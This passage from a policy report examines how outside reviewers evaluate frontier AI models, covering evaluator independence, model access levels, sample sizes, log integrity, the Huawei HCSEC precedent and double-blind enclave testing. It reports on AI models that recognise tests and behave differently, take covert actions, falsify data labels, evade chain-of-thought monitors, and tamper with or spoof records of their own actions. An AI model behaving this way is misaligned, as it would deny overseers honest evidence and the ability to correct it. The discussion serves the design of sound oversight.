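METR's critics also complain about its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has given a lot of money to research on AI catastrophe. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found the same funders and people across many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. For example, the head of one member organisation, Guidelight, had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. People with this background may see signs of catastrophe where others would not,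 which is awkward for a developer. They may also pay less attention to everyday harms to users, which a developer might find convenient. Both possibilities are reasons to include reviewers with other backgrounds, though neither makes METR's measurements wrong.

### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that a team led by Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture has far more staff than METR and knows how businesses use AI.

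Anthropic is paying for its evaluator's work directly. To its credit, it acknowledged when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better, but said that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

Accenture's interest in selling Claude may be a bigger problem than the fee. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture in equal yearly payments, each would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. In December 2025 the two companies set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which was to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, according to TechInformed. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were also to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in its largest deployment. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore embarrass Accenture in front of its own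 clients.

Accenture also has reasons to be honest. Its clients would blame it if it approved a model that then harmed them. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. That makes it less dependent on Anthropic, but gives it an interest in the whole industry's reputation.

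On the day Anthropic announced the appointment, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which more than 100 people signed. One of its minimum conditions is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture does not meet that condition. Anthropic's own test, published in October, is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could argue that it passes, because it could do without Anthropic's fees and could switch its developers to another tool, though with some difficulty. Anthropic could make the arrangement more credible by publishing what it pays Accenture and by requiring that nobody on the evaluation team reports to, or earns a bonus from, the people who sell Claude.

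### AEF-1 and the accreditation of auditors

Most current disclosures by nonprofit evaluators follow AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. AEF-1 sets out what its full title calls "minimum operating conditions". The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest, and must disclose any conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Evaluators also answer specific questions on a checklist, such as whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Readers can compare these answers across reports, which is an improvement on a general assurance of independence.

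Bak-Coleman went through the checklist and found large gaps. The employment question covers only current employment. One member of the METR team that assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could correctly answer "No". METR disclosed the discussions in its own report, which was Bak-Coleman's source, but a less candid evaluator could have completed the checklist without mentioning them. Similarly, an economist who had recently left OpenAI for METR worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist does not show this.

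AEF-1 also does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shares in it. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Curi reported that Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Rivals would have the skill and no wish to flatter, but they make poor reviewers because they would be tempted to exaggerate the faults they found and copy whatever was useful.

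Medicine has a more practical rule for competitors. Two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion of a treatment guideline but not vote on the relevant recommendations. An evaluation team could similarly let a recent employee explain a developer's systems while others write the conclusions. Most of the other gaps would close if AEF-1's questions covered the past two to four years, discussions about jobs, close relatives and donors' shareholdings. The answers would take longer to collect and would expose some private matters, but a team could report those in general terms. Bak-Coleman observes that no checklist can stop an evaluator from hoping to be invited back.

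Evaluators fill in AEF-1 themselves, whereas accreditation would have an outside authority check them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the White House Accord for calling for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could, for instance, assess safeguards it had helped to design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work starts, and independent checks on the quality of assessments.

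Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain customers if accreditation became the rule, but the gap in the Accord is real. The accounting profession's American institute and a company called AIUC have already combined SOC 2, an established examination of a company's internal controls, with a certificate for AI agents that requires new tests every quarter. This could help a business decide whether to buy an AI agent, but nobody could use it to judge whether a frontier developer is about to lose control of a model. Desai accepts that experience of assurance does not qualify a firm to assess every aspect of an AI system.

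Accreditation can keep out incompetent reviewers and give the public somewhere to complain. But Gujarat's pollution auditors had the required degrees and certificates, and many still made up readings because the plants they audited could hire someone else. An accrediting body for AI would do more good if it also chose and paid the reviewers. It would also need protection from political pressure. The American government's testing centre may lack such protection now that its officials report informally to the White House.

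Until such a body exists, developers will keep choosing their own reviewers. A developer that wanted outsiders to believe a review's findings could let someone else pick the reviewer from its shortlist, commit several years of fees in advance, and publish what other business it does with the reviewer.

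## Deciding what information and model access reviewers need

Reviewers can judge only the evidence they see, however independent they are, and the evidence they need depends on the claim they are checking. To find out whether a company followed its own release policy, a reviewer needs decision records and interviews but may not need access to the model. Those records are of little use for finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which requires testing a version that doesn't refuse to answer.

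Whoever drafts the mandate should therefore write down the claim first and then ask what evidence could prove it wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building evaluations around developers' safety claims in this way. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it under control:

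- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
- The model's reasoning would give it away.

Six Apollo staff are to examine these four areas at OpenAI over four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Starting from claims also protects the developer, which can ask what each request for access is meant to test.

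### Matching claims to access

The table gives the least access that could seriously test six common claims.

| Claim | Model access | Records and people | Time and computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model treats two groups of people alike | Outputs | An account of how people use the model | Many queries, modest computing power |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Outputs and chain of thought from a version without safeguards; fine-tuning if users will be able to fine-tune it | The developer's own test methods and results | About 20 business days; enough computing power for repeated attempts at hard tasks |
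| The safeguards work | The full system, with the ability to switch filters on and off | A description of the safeguards and their known weaknesses | Weeks of sustained attack |
| The model does not covertly work against its developer | Raw chain of thought; activations if the model may recognise tests | Logs of internal use | Thousands of runs if the behaviour is rare |
| Training did not reward bad conduct | Versions of the model saved during training | Samples of training data, the scoring rules and a log of changes to the training | Work alongside the training run |
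| The company followed its policy | Usually none | Decision records, release checklists, interviews | Weeks; little computing power |

Reviewers testing for dangerous abilities need a version of the model without safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Developers test this way themselves. OpenAI switched off GPT-6 Astra's production safeguards to measure how well it could turn known software flaws into working attacks, and the model scored 100% on one of the benchmarks. A reviewer with access only to the public version might have seen mostly refusals.

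To assess safeguards, the reviewer needs to know which layer stopped an attack. A system may combine a filter on the user's request, the model's training to refuse and a second filter on its answer. If an attack fails with everything switched on, the reviewer can turn off one filter at a time to see whether the remaining layers still stop it. The filters' scores also show how close the attack came to passing each filter.

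Claims about training are the hardest to test because a model might develop a bad tendency halfway through and then learn to hide it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes three kinds of review. A reviewer can test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A deeper review would inspect the training examples and the rules that rewarded the model's answers. The third relies on the developer to share a record of what went wrong during training and how it responded.

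The record matters because a series of sensible repairs can have a bad overall effect. If a developer responds to alarming passages in a model's chain of thought by adding training examples with nicer-looking reasoning, and does this often enough, it may teach the model to write reassuring reasoning without changing what the model tends to do. A reviewer who saw only the finished model, or even all the training data, could miss this. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows which repairs are harmful, or how to test for scheming correctly even with perfect access.

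Release checklists may not show whether a company's staff followed its policy. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors interview staff in safety, security, policy and product. A reviewer who spoke only to the safety team could easily miss pressure from the product team.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separate three things often lumped together as "access": what reviewers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have for the review. They combine these into three access levels.

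| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box: outputs, chain of thought, checkpoints, versions without safety training, filters on or off | Adds grey-box: fine-tuning, control of how the model picks words, word probabilities, filters' scores | Adds white-box: activations, gradients, full access to the filters, custom training methods |
| Information | Minimal: topics in the training data, system prompt, list of safeguards, short statements about internal tests | Substantial: detailed test methods and settings for tools and data | Comprehensive: full internal test reports, contents of the training data, software built around the model |
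| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Models with significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the results |

The word probabilities at AL2 show how likely the model is to write each possible next word or part of a word. Gradients, at AL3, show how small changes inside the model would alter its output. Even AL1, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, gives a reviewer more than a paying customer gets.

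They match AL1 to "best practice" in the EU's code of practice, AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, but accept that others may read the code differently. They think leading developers could already provide AL2. In January 2026, they regarded AL3 as experimental because outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models.

The argument for deeper access is mainly that it reduces errors. Reviewers who can only sample outputs may miss a dangerous ability because they didn't find the right prompt. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and attacks on the model's internal workings can expose weaknesses that ordinary questions don't reach. Deeper access can also prevent false alarms, which benefits developers too, because reviewers have more context and can repeat a surprising result.

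The risks grow with each level of access. A version of the model without safety training could help a dishonest reviewer carry out a cyberattack. Researchers have used word probabilities to work out details of a model's internal design, and access to activations and gradients makes this easier. Reviewers who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

A developer can sometimes make up for limited access of one kind by giving more of another. For instance, word probabilities let a reviewer reach a firm result from fewer samples, which helps if time is short. But complete training records are a poor substitute for white-box access when the reviewer is looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. And a reviewer with three days can't make much use of thousands of pages of documents.

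The levels are useful shorthand in a contract or public report, but they are too coarse for deciding what a reviewer needs, because a higher level tends to bring more of all three kinds of access. An auditor checking compliance with a release policy may need AL3 documents and no model access, while a reviewer looking for signs of deception may need activations but not the full training data.

### How much difference access makes

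Charnock and colleagues relied on earlier studies and expert opinion to define their access levels. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what auditors gain from deeper access and compared it with the gain from more queries or computing power.

In this framework, an auditor wants to know some fact ψ about a model. The auditor collects information S from the model, and a small neural network h, called a probe, uses S to compute an estimate, ψ̂ = h(S). The researchers know the true answer, so they can score the estimate.

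They write the auditor's resources as r = (ℓ, n, p), where ℓ is the depth of access, from the model's final answer back through its internal layers, n is the number of queries, and p is the computing power, measured by the size of the probe. For each combination of resources, they try a range of probe designs and record the best score, P(r). They then draw contour lines through the combinations that score equally well. If shallow access with many queries scores as well as deep access with few, the auditor can trade one for the other. If more access doesn't change the score, it isn't worth asking for.

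P(r) is a lower bound, since a better method might achieve more with the same resources. A developer therefore can't cite a low score as proof that extra access would be useless.

The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries to estimate each model's gap. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap describes the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and with a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10.

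The second task was to catch a cheating developer. When the auditor sent a query, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random false response more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With only the model's final yes-or-no answer, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe also had the model's raw numerical output, by 0.06 with the last internal layer and by 0.05 with the first. The middle layer added almost nothing.

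The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In every training example of a lie, a model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly. Access to the internal layer nearest the output improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 100 transcripts and access to that one layer scored 0.92, while a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and access to that layer scored 0.98.

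These results suggest a compromise that the three access levels don't include. Charnock and colleagues don't list activations until AL3, where the auditor gets all of them. For lie detection, a developer could provide activations from one layer and keep the rest private without weakening the audit much. But the right layer depends on the task, and deeper layers of Mistral, one of the four models, continued to yield useful information.

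The lie detectors also did badly on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and access, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind used in training to 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model's false denial that it knew something harmful. More training data often made this worse. A reviewer who reports that a detector found no lies should therefore say which kinds it was trained on.

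The first two experiments used tiny models, and the third used a benchmark instead of a real audit, so the exact trade-offs are unlikely to hold for a frontier model. But the results are a good reason to specify queries and computing power in a mandate as carefully as model access.

### What a limited number of runs can show

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether an AI agent ever deletes the logs of its own actions, and suppose it does so once in every 1,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing this at least once in n runs is:

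1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

A reviewer who runs the agent 300 times has about a 26% chance of seeing it delete its logs, even though it would do so about 1,000 times in a million tasks. The reviewer needs about 2,995 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The same calculation limits what a reviewer can claim after a clean result. If 300 runs show no deleted logs, the reviewer can say that the test had a 95% chance of catching any behaviour that occurs in at least about 1 in 100 runs. After 2,995 clean runs, that rate falls to 1 in 1,000. Neither result shows that the agent never deletes its logs. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a good approximation of the rate.

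An access quota therefore limits what reviewers can conclude. If each run takes an hour, 2,995 runs take about 125 days one after another, but only about 30 hours if the developer allows 100 at once. A contract that promises a month of access but permits few simultaneous runs may provide much less access than it appears to. The runs must also cover the situations that matter, because thousands of attempts at one programming task provide little evidence of how the agent behaves when someone threatens to shut it down.

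Deeper access can sometimes reduce the number of test runs a reviewer needs. If the bad behaviour is a short answer, the reviewer can get its probability directly from the model instead of running the model repeatedly until the answer appears. This is much harder for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because it could do the same bad thing, such as deleting a log, through many different sequences of steps.

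All this assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. If it instead recognises half of the tests and always behaves well in those, the chance of catching the behaviour in 2,995 runs falls from 95% to about 78%, and the reviewer needs about 5,990 runs to get back to 95%. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs is enough. The reviewer usually doesn't know which case applies.

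Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also mentioned in 41% to 51% of samples that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days with the model. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures in its own alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

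### The case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that reviewers should now assume that models recognise tests and that this affects the results. Its best evidence is an experiment with OpenAI's o3, in which the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed passages where the model reasoned that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

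Reviewers who read only a model's chain of thought will miss any suspicion of being tested that the model doesn't write down. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written signs of test awareness at a rate of 0.8%, but estimated from the model's activations that the unwritten rate was 6.5%. Models may also learn to hide their reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors, mostly in experiments where they were told to do so.

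Apollo Research therefore recommends that evaluators looking for deception have access to at least the model's raw chain of thought, its activations, its tools and versions with fewer safeguards, and that they be able to fine-tune it. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of tests by altering its activations, as Anthropic has done, Apollo recommends that outside evaluators be able to do the same. It also recommends that they generally get the kinds of access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works equally well.

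The last recommendation, equal access, is the most useful in a negotiation, because a developer that relied on activations to conclude that its model was safe can hardly argue that they are irrelevant to checking that conclusion. But equal access is not enough if the developer's own tests were poor, so a mandate should treat it as a minimum.

Some of the evidence supports asking for less access. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which a developer could allow without revealing any activations. More realistic tests may also help. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code. The models rarely showed signs of recognising the test, and they didn't scheme unless the researchers gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act more independently.

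That approach still requires another kind of access, because an outsider would need the company's internal code to build such a convincing test. It may also become less effective as models improve. In October, Apollo reported a significant rise in remarks about being tested, such as "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought", from Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon, although the tests were different.

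Reviewers also can't rely on activations alone. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues studied used activations and still did badly on new kinds of lie. Apollo's case for giving reviewers access to activations is strong when they are testing for deception in models that recognise tests, but much weaker when they are testing for something else, such as fairness.

### Objections about theft, cost and delay

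Developers worry that deeper access will expose trade secrets and private data. They have reason to be careful, since people with only black-box access have extracted training data from models and used the models' answers to train rival models.

Apollo Research distinguishes between two kinds of secret. Some information is valuable only in bulk, such as a large collection of training data or millions of lines of reasoning. A developer can keep this on its own machines and limit how much a reviewer can copy. Other secrets, such as an improvement to a training algorithm, fit into a sentence or two. Once a reviewer understands one of these, technical controls can't stop them from sharing it, and the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. A developer therefore has better grounds for refusing to explain a new algorithm than for refusing to let a reviewer search its training data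 on the premises.

Reviewers can get white-box access through a controlled connection that lets them request activations or run fine-tuning while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This reduces the risk of theft, but someone could still reconstruct parts of the model from the data sent over the connection.

Developers need staff to set up secure access for reviewers, answer their questions and supervise their visits, and the people who know how to do this are often busy with the next release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the review and using standard terms so that the parties don't have to negotiate everything from scratch. Long tests of a finished model can also delay its release. If the developer keeps changing the model during testing, the reviewer may test a version that nobody will use.

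Reviews of training could avoid much of this delay because they happen during training. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, whose secrets are worth less to a competitor, or with only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently. The reviewer could also send the developer a fixed set of tests to run on its own checkpoints, which Apollo thinks developers could try immediately. This exposes the least information, but the reviewer can't follow up an odd result without asking the developer to run more tests.

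## Checking that the evidence is complete and keeping it confidential

A developer can give a reviewer all the access the contract promises and still leave out important evidence. The omission may be accidental, because a large company may not know everything its own teams have done. Developers also worry that a reviewer who has seen their secrets will leak them, lose them to hackers or take them to a competitor. Solving one problem can make the other worse, because the simplest way to check that evidence is complete is to let more people see more of it.

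### Written answers and interviews

The cheapest check is to make the developer put its assumptions in writing. METR tried this in 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, had argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. But METR's assessment relied on facts that only Anthropic knew, so it sent the company an "assurance checklist". Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer. The assumptions included these:

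- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken an ability its safety policy tracks.
- The model had no surprising features that would change its dangerous abilities and that METR had not heard about.
- Anthropic had not trained the model to make its chain of thought look innocent.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it.
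- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.
- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for estimating the model's dangerous abilities.

The last item is the most useful one to copy, because it turns an omission into a false statement.

METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew they were wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately for one-to-one interviews. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person, whose account did not substantially contradict the company's.

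The checklist did uncover one mistake, which shows that an outsider's questions can help even a company that is trying to be accurate. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The mistake mattered because Anthropic's case depended partly on the model's written reasoning revealing any bad intentions. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes the company's explanation that "internal miscommunications" had become clear only in response to METR's questions.

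Questioning a developer offers limited protection against a company that is lying. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective compute from earlier models to Claude Opus 4, although those estimates affected its view of the model's abilities. It also could not publish Anthropic's answers, so outsiders could not check them for errors. METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many points and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. In its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had answers to more than two dozen questions and had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. This gave METR more to cross-check, although the answers still came from Anthropic.

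Interviews could give more reliable evidence if the reviewer picked people from a staff list instead of relying on volunteers, who may be unusually loyal or unusually unhappy. One employee rarely knows how the whole company works, so a reviewer can put the same question separately to people in different teams, without their managers present and without telling the company who said what. A reviewer can also ask other evaluators what they found. For example, Anthropic allowed METR to ask Apollo Research what it had observed when it tested an early version of Opus 4.

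### Samples and logs

A reviewer of documents or transcripts needs to choose which ones to read. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 transcripts show an AI agent misbehaving. A random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the company removes those 100 before the reviewer draws the sample, the chance is zero, however many transcripts the reviewer reads.

The reviewer therefore has to check the list as well as the sample. One way is to compare the list with a record that someone else keeps for another purpose. If a company's computing bills show 12,000 runs and its list has 10,000, the company has to explain the difference. The company should also finalize the list before it learns which items the reviewer wants. OpenAI chose the first transcripts for METR by searching for signs of the Hugging Face intrusion. That search could find the attackers quickly but was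 likely to miss agents that had misbehaved in other ways.

A company can also make it hard to alter its logs later without being detected. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character produces a different hash. If the company gives the reviewer a hash of each day's logs at the end of that day, the reviewer can later recalculate the hash from the logs and see whether anyone has edited them. The hash does not reveal the contents of the logs.

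Hashes cannot show that a log was accurate when it was hashed. This is a particular problem with AI agents, which may be able to tamper with records of their own work. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. An investigator should therefore compare an agent's transcript with records the agent could not reach, such as the victim's or the network operator's.

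### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Britain spent a decade trying to check that the code its inspectors read matched the code running on its telephone networks. Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied equipment to several British network operators, and the government worried about the risk to national security. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government.

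Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they received it, which usually took six months. Three failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave. At the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff.

In 2014 the government set up a board to supervise the centre. A senior official of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was the deputy chair. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) includes the board's terms of reference. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed. The government also paid for a yearly audit of whether the centre could work without interference from Huawei's headquarters. The auditors, Ernst & Young, examined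 the centre's budget, hiring, planning and reports, and found no major concerns for 2017, 2018 or 2019. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) separately assessed the staff's technical skill and repeatedly called it world-class.

The evidence itself was the weak point. Programmers write readable source code, which a computer then turns into a binary, the file that runs on the equipment, in a step called a build. Inspectors who find no flaws in the source code learn little about the network unless they know that this exact code produced the binary in use. To check this, inspectors usually rebuild the product from the source code and compare the result with the binary that the company ships.

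In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board was satisfied that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Its 2017 report, published more than six years after the centre opened, reached much the same conclusion but disclosed two faults for the first time. Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only a subset of the source code, and its engineers could not build a product twice and get the same binary.

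Huawei sent all the code again by December 2017, and every new package contained more code than the old one. But when the board reported in 2018, Huawei could build only one of four trial products repeatably, and no British operator was yet using the version that could be built this way. The board said it could offer "only limited assurance" that the risks were under control.

The *Annual Report 2019* found "no material progress". No operator could install the one version that Huawei could build repeatably, because it was incompatible with other software in British networks. The build process was so disorderly that the centre and the NCSC thought Huawei should redesign it from scratch. Huawei proposed spending $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board called this only an initial budget for unspecified activities. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and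 other issues in a year. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, so bad engineering had been enough to make the inspection fail.

The *Annual Report 2020*, which covered 2019, noted limited progress and left the level of assurance unchanged. The *Annual Report 2021* reported more progress on the builds. During 2020 Huawei had supplied eight builds whose source code the centre could link to the product, and it had fixed the vulnerabilities that the centre reported. But the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. A contractual matter had also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, and the board insisted that this must not happen.

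In July 2020, after the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, the British government announced that it would remove the company from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) feared that the American rules would leave it and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre unable to provide enough assurance about some products. The evaluation centre's findings had weakened confidence in Huawei, but they did not directly cause the ban. Parliament passed a telecommunications security law in 2021, and ministers used it in 2022 to make the removal a legal duty.

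The centre told operators about flaws they would probably have missed, and the board lowered its assurance publicly even though a Huawei executive sat on it. But the centre's skilled, security-cleared inspectors worked for years with incomplete evidence, despite yearly audits and a government chair. An AI oversight body should start by checking that what it examines matches what is in use. For a language model, this means checking the weights, the standing instructions and the safety filters on the machines that serve customers. The mandate should also let the reviewer issue a limited opinion when poor records make a firmer one impossible, whether or not anyone is to blame.

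### The double-blind test of a Google model

Technical attestation, in which a computer chip produces evidence of what software it is running, can provide part of this link. In a pilot published in August 2026, AVERI used it to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. The pilot also dealt with the confidentiality of test prompts. An evaluator who sends prompts to a developer's servers reveals them, and they may then be used to train the next model. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but developers rarely share their weights.

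Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a secure enclave can protect both sides. An enclave is a protected environment on a computer whose chips encrypt the data in memory, so that the owner of the computer cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a report containing hashes of the software in the enclave. Users compare these hashes with the ones they expect before they send in any data. The method has five main steps:

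1. One party starts an enclave with a cloud computing service. The only special power this gives it is the ability to switch the enclave off.
2. Both parties ask for the signed report and check the hashes.
3. The developer uploads its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads its prompts and any code for analysing the answers. Each can hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
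4. Each party reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever party the two have agreed on, and shuts down.

AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, from a reserve set belonging to MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. They covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* contrasts this work with a 2024 trial of the same approach, in which Anthropic and Britain's institute used an old public model and public test questions, so neither had secrets to protect.

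The pilot fell short of the full design in a way that recalls the Huawei centre. Gemini relied on some of Google's proprietary code, and rewriting that code with publicly available components would have been too much work, so nobody could inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knew and accepted this. The uninspected code handled AVERI's decrypted prompts inside the enclave, so AVERI had to trust that the code could not send them out. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because Google's private signing keys go into each build. Google does publish the expected hashes and the operating system's source code, and outsiders have validated its build process.

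Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. A customer using an enclave usually worries about the cloud company but trusts that it will not conspire with the chip maker. Here, Google was both the cloud company and the developer from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that Google could not see them unless its uninspected code or its verification service misbehaved. This is still much better than sending the prompts to Google in plain text. A future test could use another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

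The attestation also did not show that the weights in the enclave were the ones that Google's customers use. To show that, the machines serving the public would have to produce similar attestations, or the evaluator would have to compare the two models' answers to many ordinary questions.

Trask and colleagues report that encryption added less than 5% to the computing required, and that the legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. Both should take less work if developers and evaluators reuse the same contracts and software. The largest models will be harder to test because they need many linked machines, whereas Flash-Lite needed only one graphics chip. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for the model.

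Double-blind testing works best with a fixed set of questions. An investigator who wants to follow up a strange answer with different code needs both parties' approval again, which could make an open-ended inquiry very slow.

### Keeping a developer's secrets

Most reviews will still require people to read confidential material. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends combining technical safeguards with contracts such as confidentiality agreements. Contracts can deter deliberate leaks, but they do little to prevent careless remarks or hacking.

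METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even among people who know which model it is. Only researchers working on the evaluation can run the model or see its answers. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

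Some of the rules address leaks that are easy to overlook. The name of a calendar event can appear on a screen outside a meeting room. A researcher who bets on a prediction market may reveal what they know about a coming release. Someone who truthfully denies having access to one company's model makes it easier to guess which company's model they do have.

METR described these measures in February 2026, along with strict login requirements and regular outside testing of its security. It then had two security incidents within three months. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case.

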